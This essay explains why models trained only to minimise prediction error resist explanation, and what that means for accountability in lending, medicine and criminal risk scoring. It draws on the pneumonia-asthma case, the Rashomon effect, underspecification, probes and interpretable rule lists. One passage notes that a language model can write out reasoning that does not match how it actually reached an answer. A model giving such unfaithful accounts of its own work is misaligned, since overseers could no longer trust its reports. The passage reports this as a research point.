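# Why models trained only for prediction are hard to explain, and what this means for accountability in medicine, law and finance

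## What a prediction model is trained to do, and what explanation and accountability mean

A prediction model is a computer program, fitted to records of past cases, that uses facts about a new case to estimate something not yet known about it. Lenders use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay, hospitals whether a tumour is malignant, and courts whether a defendant will be arrested again. In each setting, people expect whoever makes the decision to give reasons, but a model can produce accurate estimates without providing any. Researchers disagree about the remedy. Some want models simple enough for a person to follow. Others would keep the complicated models and add separate methods to explain them, or would test a model thoroughly without trying to explain it.

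### Training on past cases

Suppose a bank has records of 100,000 finished loans. Each record contains the inputs, which are the facts the bank had when the customer applied (income, debts, number of late payments, age of accounts), and the outcome, which is either default or repayment. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers. These numbers are arbitrary at the start, so the model's first estimates are arbitrary too.

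To improve its estimates, the bank needs a measure of error. One common choice is squared error, (*y* − *p*)², where *p* is the estimated probability of default and *y* is 1 if the customer defaulted and 0 if the customer repaid. An estimate of 0.2 has a squared error of 0.04 if the customer repaid and 0.64 if the customer defaulted. Software averages the squared error over the training loans, shifts the model's adjustable numbers a little in the direction that lowers the average, and repeats the step many times. The estimate with the lowest average squared error is the true frequency of default, so if one in five applicants with the same inputs defaults, the best estimate for that group is 0.2.

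A formula with enough adjustable numbers can reproduce the outcomes of the training loans, including their quirks, and still do badly on the next applicant. Developers therefore hold back some loans, usually a random share, and judge the model by its error on those. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) calls this internal validation, and reserves the term external validation for tests on people from a different place, period or setting. A bank that tests its model only on held-back loans from the same few good years learns little about how the model will do in a recession.

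Prediction-only training fits a model by minimising its prediction error, with no reward for being understandable or for finding causes. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) points out that a model can reach a low error through correlations alone. The error score also does not favour simple formulas over complicated ones, so the result is often a formula that nobody can follow.

This procedure produces most credit and criminal risk scores. It also produces most diagnostic classifiers, which assign a scan or a set of test results to a category such as benign or malignant, and base language models, which learn from passages of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Chat models start as base models, but their developers then train them further by reward, which means that people or programs score whole answers and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely.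 This later stage can favour answers that sound well explained, so claims about prediction-only training apply only partly to chat models.

### How researchers measure accuracy

Studies of prediction models usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case (a diseased patient, a borrower who defaults) above a random negative one, as *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) explained for radiologists. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

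Suppose a model estimates the chance of default for five borrowers. It gave the two who defaulted estimates of 0.6 and 0.3, and the three who repaid estimates of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a defaulter with a repayer, and the defaulter has the higher estimate in all of them except the pair 0.3 and 0.4, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Van Calster and colleagues evaluated ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, using records of 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. The AUC was 0.91, so in about 91 per cent of the possible pairs of a woman with cancer and a woman without, the woman with cancer had the higher estimate.

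AUC depends only on the order of the estimates, so it does not measure whether they are the right size. If someone divided every ADNEX estimate by 100, the AUC would stay at 0.91, but even women at extremely high risk would fall below the threshold for major surgery. Calibration is a separate property that measures whether estimates match observed frequencies, so that about 20 per cent of the people with an estimate of 20 per cent have the condition. There is also no AUC above which a model is necessarily useful, because usefulness depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

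### What an explanation can be about

Suppose the model gives an applicant a 30 per cent chance of default, the bank refuses the loan, and the applicant asks why. The applicant might want to know how the model calculated that figure, why they are at risk of default, or how the bank justifies refusing the loan.

An answer about the arithmetic might be that the applicant applied for credit six times in three months, which adds a good deal to the formula's estimate. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, observes that machine learning usually uses "explanation" in this sense, to mean an understanding of how a model works rather than how the world works, and objects that the word misleads people.

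It misleads because the applicant may well take it as an answer about causes. If the six applications followed the loss of a job, the lost wages threaten repayment, and making fewer applications would not bring them back. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between asking why the system denied me credit and asking why I am not creditworthy. Lipton gives an example from ordinary credit scoring. Borrowers who request higher credit limits but spend the same amount lower their debt ratio, the share of their available credit that they use. This improves their score without making them better able to repay.

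In standard notation, a prediction model estimates P(default | input = *x*), the frequency of default among people who happen to have the input value *x*. A causal claim concerns P(default | do(input = *x*)), the frequency that would result if someone set the input to *x*. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) uses small artificial systems with known causes to compare the effect of changing each input with its attribution, a score for how much the input contributed to a model's output. One input was a consequence of the outcome and had a high attribution, though changing it would not have affected the outcome. Another input had a large effect on the outcome, but only through an intermediate input. Its attribution was low because it added no predictive information once the model had the intermediate input. In lending, job loss could follow this pattern if it leads to default through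 missed payments. Flaxman and colleagues designed these systems to produce the divergence, so the results show that it can happen but not how common it is in credit files.

The confusion has practical consequences. A counterfactual explanation states how the inputs would have had to differ for the decision to change. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) warns that because such an explanation follows the correlations in the model, it can lead people to change things that make no causal difference. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a broader error, in which users who are shown the variables behind an output conclude that the system has real insight into the subject.

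According to Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, someone who asks why a bank turned down a credit card application wants the bank to justify its decision with reasons, as well as explain what caused it. ADNEX illustrates the difference. It outputs a probability, and surgeons need a threshold before they can act on it. Using the commonly recommended threshold of 10 per cent means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each necessary one. Van Calster and colleagues report that thresholds proposed in discussions with clinicians from several countries ranged from 5 to 40 per cent. A woman with an estimate of 20 per cent would therefore have the major operation under some of those thresholds but not others, and explaining how the model arrived at 20 per cent could not settle which threshold is right.

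A bank can also correctly describe its model's computation and the causes of default without having a legal justification for refusing a loan. Suppose that divorce lowers household income, that lower income causes defaults, and that the bank's model raises its estimate of default risk for divorced applicants. Refusing an applicant on this basis could still be illegal in the United States because, as *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) recounts, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by marital status. Conversely, a bank may have a good justification for refusing people with many late payments even if late payments are only a symptom of financial trouble.

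Writers differ on how closely a justification must match the way a decision was made. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a justification shows why a decision is good but need not describe how it was made. In *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), which is about giving reasons in law, a justification explains the decision and also argues that it was right and just. The legal definition is more demanding and fits accountability better, because a bank that defends refusing a loan with reasons that played no part in the refusal has not explained its actual decision.

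### Accountability

Much of the work on algorithms takes its definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration who was writing about the institutions of the European Union. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the loan example, the bank is the actor, and the forum might be a court, a regulator or an ombudsman. The model is neither, though the bank can use information from it to meet its own obligation to explain and justify the decision.

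Much of what is called accountability does not meet this definition. A bank that publishes its formula is transparent, but no particular body has to examine what it published. A bank that answers customers' questions out of courtesy, and faces no consequences for answering badly, has only provided information. Bovens therefore requires that consequences be possible, though they may be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and may come from a body other than the forum. For example, an ombudsman who exposes mismanagement often has to leave enforcement to parliament. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* adds a case specific to software, in which only the developers use explanation tools. The developer then supplies the information, evaluates it and decides what to do about it, so there is no outside forum.

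*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) reports that proponents of Bovens's framework regard explainability as necessary for accountability but not sufficient. The definition of accountability implies that explainability is not sufficient. The claim that it is necessary is more doubtful, since a forum could conceivably judge a bank on its model's measured error rates without understanding the model's computations. *Accountability Capture* (2025) argues that, under this framework, any record-keeping can support accountability if it helps someone give an account to a forum.

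Several people and bodies may want an account of the same decision, and they need different things from it.

| Who asks | Of whom | What the account has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Doctor or hospital | Enough about the estimate and its reliability to accept or refuse treatment |
| Defendant | Prosecution or court | The facts behind a risk score, and a way to show that they are wrong or irrelevant |
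| Borrower | Lender | The reasons for a refusal, any errors to correct, and what would change the result |
| Professional user, such as a doctor or judge | Developer or employer | When the estimate is likely to be wrong, and which facts the model leaves out |
| Regulator | Bank, hospital or agency | Records of design and testing, and results across everyone affected |
| Court | Whoever defends the decision | Reasons that a judge can hold against a legal standard |

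Patients, defendants and borrowers can ask for explanations, but they can rarely impose consequences themselves and depend on a court, a regulator or a professional tribunal to do so. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* counts people harmed by blameworthy conduct as members of the forum, entitled to demand explanations. Doctors and judges need an account from the developer and also owe one to the person in front of them. No single document will serve everyone. Martens and colleagues note that the rigorous documentation regulators ask for may conflict with the simplicity end users want.

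Identifying the actor can be just as hard. One company may build the credit model, a committee at the bank may choose the threshold, and a loan officer may sign the letter. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Courts often avoid it by holding the whole organisation to account, whereas a medical disciplinary tribunal tries to establish what the individual physician did.

### Secret models and complicated ones

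A body that is owed an account of a decision may not get one, either because the decision-maker refuses to give it or because the decision-maker is unable to. Rudin calls a function a "black box" if it is too complicated for any human to understand or if a company keeps it proprietary. A lender's three-line scoring rule is opaque to borrowers if the lender keeps it confidential. A neural network, a model made of layers of simple calculations with up to billions of adjustable numbers, remains opaque even if its developer publishes all of those numbers.

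Secrecy and complexity need different remedies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) treats secrecy as a policy choice, which legislators can reverse by requiring disclosure or giving auditors access. With complexity, reviewers may understand each component of a model and still be unable to follow all the ways the components combine. Müller distinguishes cases by who is unable to learn the reasons for a decision. If the bank could find out the reasons but does not pass them on, the opacity is "shallow" and reflects the bank's power over the customer. If the bank's own analysts cannot find out, an order to disclose will produce a file that nobody can understand. Many commercial models are both secret and complex, so a company may blame complexity when the real obstacle is confidentiality.

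### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

Developers have two broad technical strategies for dealing with complexity. The first is to constrain the model during training so that a person can follow how it reaches an output, which makes it an interpretable model. The bank might use a scorecard with six lines, each adding or subtracting points, which a loan officer can total by hand. The second is to train whatever model predicts best and then use a separate method to produce an explanation of its outputs, called a post hoc explanation. The bank might combine several hundred decision trees and attach to each refusal a list of the inputs with the highest attributions.

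The scorecard is its own explanation. A second algorithm produces the list of attributions, so the list may not be faithful, meaning it may not correctly describe what the model computes. An unfaithful explanation can still sound sensible. Martens and colleagues give the example of an explanation that cites "employment stability" when the model does not use it.

What counts as interpretable is partly a matter of judgement. Lipton describes a strict standard under which a person should be able to work through every step from the inputs and the model's numbers to the prediction in reasonable time. By that standard, no type of model is guaranteed to be interpretable, since a very deep decision tree or a linear formula with thousands of terms can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Rudin is far more confident than Lipton that interpretable models can replace black boxes, but she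 also holds that no single definition of interpretability covers every field. For tabular records like the bank's, she mentions sparsity, the use of only a few inputs, as a useful measure, because people can handle only about seven items at once.

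## The argument that training for prediction leaves little to explain

Some critics of prediction-only training think the difficulty begins before anyone chooses an explanation method. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, a position paper on language models in public administration, law and healthcare, Leonelli (2026) argues that these systems lack structured reasoning and that explanations added afterwards have no formal relationship to the process that produced the output.

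Leonelli offers no experiments, but other researchers have found evidence for four claims that are in line with the argument. The formula that predicts best can differ from the one that correctly describes how an outcome comes about. A model can reach a low error by using correlations, whether or not they reflect causes. Many different formulas can reach the same low error, and the choice between them can depend on chance. Finally, the error score does not reward readable parts or truthful stated reasons. All four claims are well supported, but together they establish less than Leonelli's conclusion.

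### The best predictor can be the wrong model

It seems natural to assume that the most accurate model is the one closest to the truth. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, explains why this can fail. When someone fits a model to a sample of cases and applies it to a new one, the expected squared error has three parts:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the variation in the outcome that remains even with a perfect formula. Bias is the gap between the model's estimate, averaged over many possible samples, and the true average outcome. Variance measures how much the estimate would change from one sample to the next. A scientist testing a theory wants as little bias as possible, because bias means the formula is wrong. Someone who only wants predictions cares about the total error from all three sources, so they can benefit from accepting some bias if it reduces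 variance by more.

Suppose a bank wants to predict its loss on a specialised type of loan but has made only 50 of them. Two inputs, independent of each other, affect the loss. The bank has rescaled each input to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The noise also has a variance of 1. When the weaker input rises by one unit, the loss rises by 0.1 on average.

If the bank leaves out the weaker input, each prediction is off by 0.1 times the input's value. The squared input averages 1, so the omission adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the expected error. If the bank keeps the input, it must estimate the input's effect from 50 noisy records. The variance of that estimate is about 1/50, which adds about 0.02 to the expected error. The bank therefore predicts better by leaving out a real cause.

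Shmueli gives a general condition for when dropping an input improves prediction. In the bank's case, it is met when the noise variance exceeds *n* × (effect)², where *n* is the number of records. With 50 records, the noise variance of 1 exceeds 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, so the bank should drop the weaker input. The two sides are equal at 100 records, and above that the bank should keep it. Correlation between the inputs raises this threshold. A correlation of 0.9 multiplies the right-hand side by 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so the bank needs about 526 records before keeping the weaker input improves prediction. If the bank drops it, the weight on the stronger input also absorbs 0.09 of the missing effect of 0.1 and no longer measures that input's own effect.

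When a lender has 100,000 records, estimating one extra effect adds almost no error to its predictions, so this result matters more to a hospital studying a rare disease than to a large bank. The result also concerns whether a formula is true, not whether it is easy to read. The formula without the weaker input is shorter and easier to follow than the true one.

However, large samples do not remove every gap between prediction and truth. Shmueli attributes the gap partly to measurement, since the recorded inputs only imperfectly represent the concepts in a theory. A theory of default might concern how financially stretched a household is, while the bank has only a debt ratio. Even a theory that is entirely wrong can produce useful predictions. Navigators went on using Ptolemaic astronomy, which puts the Earth at the centre, long after astronomers had rejected it. Shmueli therefore treats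 predictive accuracy and explanatory power as separate qualities that every model has to some degree.

### Correlation is enough for a low error

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case, a mid-1990s project that tried using machine learning to estimate pneumonia patients' chances of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of records they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple formula that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability.

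The project also tried a less accurate method that produces readable rules. The researchers noticed a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to send asthmatic patients home would have withheld the treatment that lowered their death rate.

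In the causal notation used earlier, the models estimated P(death | asthma) among patients who received the usual care, but the hospital needed P(death | asthma, do(treat at home)). Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 per cent of asthmatic patients die with the usual intensive care and 30 per cent would die at home. Squared error is lowest at the recorded frequency, so training would push the model towards 5 per cent, but doctors deciding whom to send home need the 30 per cent estimate.

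Testing on held-back patients would not reveal the mistake, because they received the same care. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) lists asthma, chest pain and heart disease as conditions that appeared to lower risk, and notes that a model gains test accuracy by predicting lower risk in such cases. Caruana adds that the model suits a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer presumably wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care, which is what the model estimates.

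The researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as removing that input, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network could rate them as low risk.

Later work suggests the worry was reasonable. Caruana and colleagues fitted a modern readable model to records of 14,199 patients from the same project. It reproduced the asthma pattern and also gave lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, possibly because they too received earlier and more aggressive care. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the researchers wrote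 that they believed the old neural network had also learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody knew at the time because the rule-based method had produced no rules about those conditions.

The fault in the asthma case came from the records and from the goal of predicting them, and complexity made it harder to find. Logistic regression, one of the simplest models in use, learned the same pattern. The researchers inferred that the neural network had learned it because the rule-based model had. That is plausible, since both learned from similar records, but Caruana and colleagues do not report that anyone confirmed it in the network. The case therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the argument against black boxes it is often used to make.

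The case also shows that an explanation of a model can be worth knowing even when the model is wrong about causes. The rule-based model lowered its estimate of risk for patients with asthma, although asthma does not actually reduce that risk. The researchers could see the danger because they could read the rule. With logistic regression, they could also correct the error by changing the weight on asthma from negative to positive or zero.

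### Many models predict equally well

Any accurate model of the pneumonia records would have included the asthma pattern, because that pattern improved predictions. In other cases the records don't determine which patterns a model uses, and equally accurate models rely on different ones.

Very different formulas can predict almost equally well. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses to a crime agree on the facts but give very different accounts of what happened. Suppose a statistician wants the best formula that uses five of 30 inputs. There are about 140,000 ways to choose them, and usually many of the resulting formulas have errors within 1 per cent of the lowest. Breiman gives an example of three such formulas that share almost no inputs, so the inputs that appear to matter depend on which formula is used.

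More flexible models behave the same way. Breiman found that removing a random 2 or 3 per cent of the training cases could produce a very different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data with three inputs, changing only the random starting numbers, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Researchers now use the term "Rashomon set" for the different models that predict about equally well on the same data.

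The simplest way to create such a set is to duplicate an input. Suppose the bank buys data from two credit bureaus, whose counts of late payments, *x*₁ and *x*₂, match for every customer in its past records. An applicant has two late payments, so both counts are 2. The table compares three formulas for the applicant's risk points. The credit given to each input is its weight multiplied by its value.

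| Formula | Risk points | Credit to *x*₁ | Credit to *x*₂ | Risk points if the second bureau changes its figure to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| *x*₂ | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ | 2 | 6 | −4 | 6 |

The three formulas have the same output for every past customer, and therefore the same error. No amount of similar data could distinguish them. Yet they imply incompatible explanations of the applicant's score. Under the last formula, late payments reported by the second bureau reduce the risk, and no loan officer would accept that as a reason.

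All three lists of credits are faithful, since each correctly describes its own formula. They disagree because the formulas differ, so even a perfect explanation method would not remove the disagreement. The formulas also give different scores once the bureaus' records differ. Suppose the second bureau deletes both late payments because it recorded them by mistake. The first formula still gives 2 points, the second gives 0, and the third gives 6, so a correction that should help the applicant triples the third score.

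Close substitutes are common among inputs, though exact duplicates are rare. Breiman reanalysed records of 155 hepatitis patients with 19 inputs, using a random forest, a model in which many decision trees vote on the answer. Inputs 12 and 17 were highly correlated. The forest had an error rate of 14.3 per cent with either one alone, and using both did not improve it. Earlier, the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron had repeated a previous analysis on 500 random resamples of the records. None of the four inputs selected in the original analysis was selected in more than 60 per cent of the resamples. Breiman's explanation was that inputs 12 and 17 stood in for each other, so a formula that contained one gained little from adding the other.

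A developer can settle the choice by adding a preference to the training. Many methods penalise large weights, for instance by adding the sum of the squared weights to the error. Among formulas that fit the bank's duplicated inputs equally well, this penalty favours ½*x*₁ + ½*x*₂, which credits each bureau with 1. The result is more sensible, but the preference came from the developer, not from the loan records.

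D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied how this affects models built for real use. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on data held back from training. They distinguish this from structural failure, in which the best predictor has to include a misleading pattern. One of their examples is a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons drew around suspicious lesions. The ink was a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the outcome in the training data but is unrelated to what the model is meant to detect. Training the model again should reproduce a structural failure, but if the problem is underspecification, the new model may behave differently.

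To detect this, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model several times, changing only the random seed, which sets random choices such as the starting weights. They tested the copies on cases that differed from the training data in a specific way. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease performed similarly on ordinary test images, but their AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration for each familiar camera but clearly different calibration for the new one.

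D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury in hospital patients, using three network designs with five random seeds each. All had similar accuracy. The records covered 703,782 patients and included the times of blood tests, which partly reflect hospital routine because most patients have the relevant test in the morning, while those who need closer watching have it at other times too. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury, accuracy fell and varied more between versions. They also compared two versions that differed only in their seed and that standard testing would have treated as interchangeable. One reacted far more strongly to the changes than the other, and most of the decisions that changed in one version were for different patients or times than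 those that changed in the other.

D'Amour and colleagues describe one of their weaker results as exploratory. Ten copies of a model for skin conditions also varied in accuracy across skin types, but for most types the variation could have been sampling noise. Still, changing only the seed probably understates the general problem, because developers also make many other choices that hardly affect test accuracy.

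Models can differ even when their predictions agree. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares attributions across pairs of neural networks that put the same input in the same category, and treats low agreement between the attributions as evidence that the networks reached that category in different ways. A bank that retrains its model could therefore still refuse the same applicant, but for different reasons.

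The bank could still explain the refusal truthfully. If the model it used counted late payments from the first bureau, those payments were part of the reason. But the bank could not claim that its records had required that reason. If an equally accurate model would have approved the applicant, the bank would also have to justify choosing the model it used.

The Rashomon effect can also help people who want explanations. Where many models predict equally well, a developer may be able to pick one with better properties without losing accuracy. In a preliminary experiment in the kidney study, for example, a version trained without the time stamps was just as accurate on the ordinary test. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, uses this reasoning to argue against Breiman's view that accurate models generally have to be complex.

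### What the error score leaves out

A model might rely on sensible patterns and still be impossible to explain, because its internal workings do not divide into parts that mean anything to a person. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) identify three properties that post hoc explanation methods depend on but ordinary training does not reward: internal parts that correspond to meaningful units, sensible behaviour when an input is missing, and stated reasons that match the computation.

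Each layer of a neural network produces a long list of numbers. Researchers often look for meaning in these numbers with a probe, a small separate classifier trained to recognise a concept from them. For example, a probe might use a language model's internal numbers to detect whether a sentence is in the past tense. But a probe's success shows only that the information is present, and the network may never use it. Madsen and colleagues cite experiments in which probes recovered information with high accuracy even from randomised internal numbers.

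A common way to measure how much an input matters is to remove it and see how the output changes. Most models cannot accept a blank, so the explanation method has to insert some other value, often zero. If the training data contained no similar cases, the new output is unreliable and reveals little about the input's role.

In the pneumonia records, 91 per cent of patients have a heart rate of 0, which means that staff did not measure it or assumed it was normal. Suppose an explanation method removes a patient's dangerously fast heart rate by replacing it with 0. The model would treat the patient as having a normal heart rate, so the method would compare fast with normal instead of known with unknown, as intended. If staff had measured every patient's heart rate, a value of 0 would be unlike any living patient's, and the model's output might be meaningless.

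The problem with stated reasons arises only in models that produce text. A language model can write out steps before its answer that look like an account of how it reached that answer. Prediction-only training includes no check that these steps match the internal computation, so the model can reach an answer in one way and describe another. Later training by reward does not automatically fix this, because people who score answers can see whether the reasoning is convincing but not whether it matches the computation.

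Madsen and colleagues have a stake in this argument because they work for Guide Labs. The company built Steerling-8B, a language model trained with interpretability requirements, as an alternative to the approach they criticise. Their case against post hoc methods rests mainly on other researchers' published experiments, which makes it easier to trust, but the strength of their claims varies. They say that each kind of post hoc method "can in principle succeed" and that ordinary training just does not guarantee it. Elsewhere they write that the structures these methods look for "were never created".

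The stronger statement does not follow, because training can produce a property without rewarding it directly if the property helps with prediction. Madsen and colleagues mention that researchers have found internal features in language models that respond to recognisable subjects such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They reply that finding such a feature does not prove that the model uses it to compute answers. That is fair, but it leaves open what any particular model contains.

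### Whether accurate prediction forces a model to learn real structure

The main objection to the argument is that prediction is hard, and a model may have to learn something real about its subject to do it well. Breiman held this view. He argued that higher predictive accuracy goes with more reliable information about the process behind the data, and that statisticians who trusted simple formulas with poor accuracy were deceiving themselves.

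Breiman's hepatitis example supports his argument, because a less readable model led him to a more useful input. Of the 155 patients, 32 died, so predicting that everyone survives would be wrong 20.6 per cent of the time. Logistic regression with all 19 inputs had an error rate of 17.4 per cent. Its weights suggested that inputs 7 and 11 mattered most, but a formula with only those two had an error rate of 22.9 per cent, worse than predicting that everyone survives. The random forest, which is much harder to read, had an error rate of 12.3 per cent, and its results suggested that inputs 12 and 17 mattered most. Logistic regression with input 12 alone then had an error rate of 15.7 per cent, lower than with all 19 inputs.

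This is evidence about which inputs carry information, but an input can carry information without being a cause. Shmueli makes a similar but more cautious claim, that predictive models can help uncover potential causal mechanisms and suggest new hypotheses. Researchers must then test those hypotheses in other ways.

Planetary motion allows a stricter test because physicists already know the law behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. On systems held back from training, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions (an R² above 0.9999).

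They then checked whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. They trained the network further on examples of the force itself, and used software to search for a formula that matched the network's answers. For five samples of solar systems, the software returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. The software found the correct law every time for a comparison model that was given the masses, positions and velocities directly.

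Vafa and colleagues found something similar with Othello, a board game in which players place discs on a grid. Networks trained on lists of moves chose a legal next move about 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers further trained one of these networks to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right, so it had recovered enough of the board for its original task of predicting moves.

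These tests measure how a network behaves after further training on a new task, so they do not directly show how it predicted the orbits. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked inside the orbit network and found that it had never learned an accurate map of space. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 numbered bins, and the network began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Without an accurate map, it could hardly calculate distances or forces.

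Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on simulated orbits with continuous coordinates, adding noise to the past positions so the networks would learn to tolerate small errors. When a network could use 100 past positions, probes could read the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit from its internal numbers almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998. When it could use only two, probes read the ellipse less accurately but could read the gravitational force with an R² of about 0.999.

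This supports the objection, since planets do move in ellipses, as Kepler discovered before Newton explained why. With suitable inputs, a network trained only to predict had learned something true. But the networks given more past positions predicted more accurately, so a developer who compared them on error alone would have chosen the one with Kepler's ellipses over the one with Newton's forces. To get the forces, Liu and colleagues had to restrict the network, and they knew which restriction to try because they already knew Newton's law. They also relied on probes, which give more direct evidence that the information was present than of how the network used it.

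What a model learns therefore depends on what lowers its error on the cases it receives. A model can extend an orbit using only ellipses, and it can find a legal move from an incomplete picture of the board. In the pneumonia project, a model could predict well by linking asthma to survival, because every record came from a hospital that gave asthmatics extra care. If the records had included many asthmatics treated at home, a model that rated asthmatics as low risk would have made large errors on them. More varied data can force a model to learn something closer to the causes, but as Caruana and colleagues point out, varying patients' treatment to collect such data is usually unethical.

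The evidence indicates that training a model only for prediction does not guarantee a meaningful explanation. Low prediction error does not show that a model's weights match causes, that an equally accurate model would have relied on the same inputs, or that the model's internal parts mean anything. A hospital or bank that offers an explanation needs separate evidence for it.

Some of the examples show that a model trained only for prediction can be explained. Anyone who has the formula 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ can calculate, after training, exactly how much each input contributed to an applicant's score. This account has a formal relationship to the computation, which Leonelli says explanations added afterwards lack, and it would show a loan officer if the model rewarded late payments. Nobody can simply read such an account off the weights of a large network. Whether a method can produce one that is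 both faithful and short enough to use depends on the method and on what theorems and experiments can establish about it.

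## The case for models built to be understood, and what they cost in accuracy

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that for high-stakes decisions, developers should train models people can read, rather than train unreadable models and explain them afterwards. Her argument is partly about what an explanation can be and partly about how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. The second part matters more in practice, because a hospital has little reason to prefer a black box to a readable model that predicts just as well.

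### Why Rudin rejects explanations added afterwards

Rudin concludes that any post hoc explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that matched the model's computation in every case would itself be a readable version of the model, and the bank could discard the original. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and an applicant cannot tell which group they are in.

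A second model can reproduce the outputs of the first from different inputs, so even close agreement does not show which inputs the first model uses. ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted a linear formula that included race to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. ProPublica alleged that COMPAS depends on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

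The claim that explanations must be wrong applies to explanations meant to stand in for the whole model. A statement about part of a model can still be true. "Your late payments added two points" can be exactly right even though nobody could rebuild the formula from it. Rudin separately objects that partial explanations can leave out too much to be useful. A saliency map, for example, highlights the regions of an image that most affected a model's output. For one photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look much the same, so they don't show what the model did with the highlighted regions.

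Readable models also make mistakes easier to find, including mistakes in the records. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If staff have a 1 per cent chance of mistyping each entry, independently of the other entries, the chance of at least one mistake on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent. With five entries it would be about 5 per cent, and the defendant could check all of them. A reader can also see what a readable model leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

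Rudin came to this view partly through a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. The team improved performance more by reading the results, correcting the data and discarding false assumptions about how the records were produced.

### How readable models reach an output

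A rule list is a series of if-then rules. The reader starts at the top and stops at the first rule that applies. Rudin gives an example that an algorithm called CORELS found in records from Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. Men aged 18 to 20: arrest.
2. Anyone else aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences: arrest.
3. Anyone else with more than three prior offences: arrest.
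4. Everyone else: no arrest.

A 22-year-old with two prior offences matches the second line, so the list predicts arrest. A 30-year-old with the same record reaches the last line, and the list predicts no arrest. The list also predicts arrest for every 19-year-old man, whatever his record. A defence lawyer can see that immediately and object to it.

CORELS chooses the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

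where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule earns its place only by lowering the error by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses theorems to discard large groups of lists without testing them. For the Broward County records, it found the best list in under a minute.

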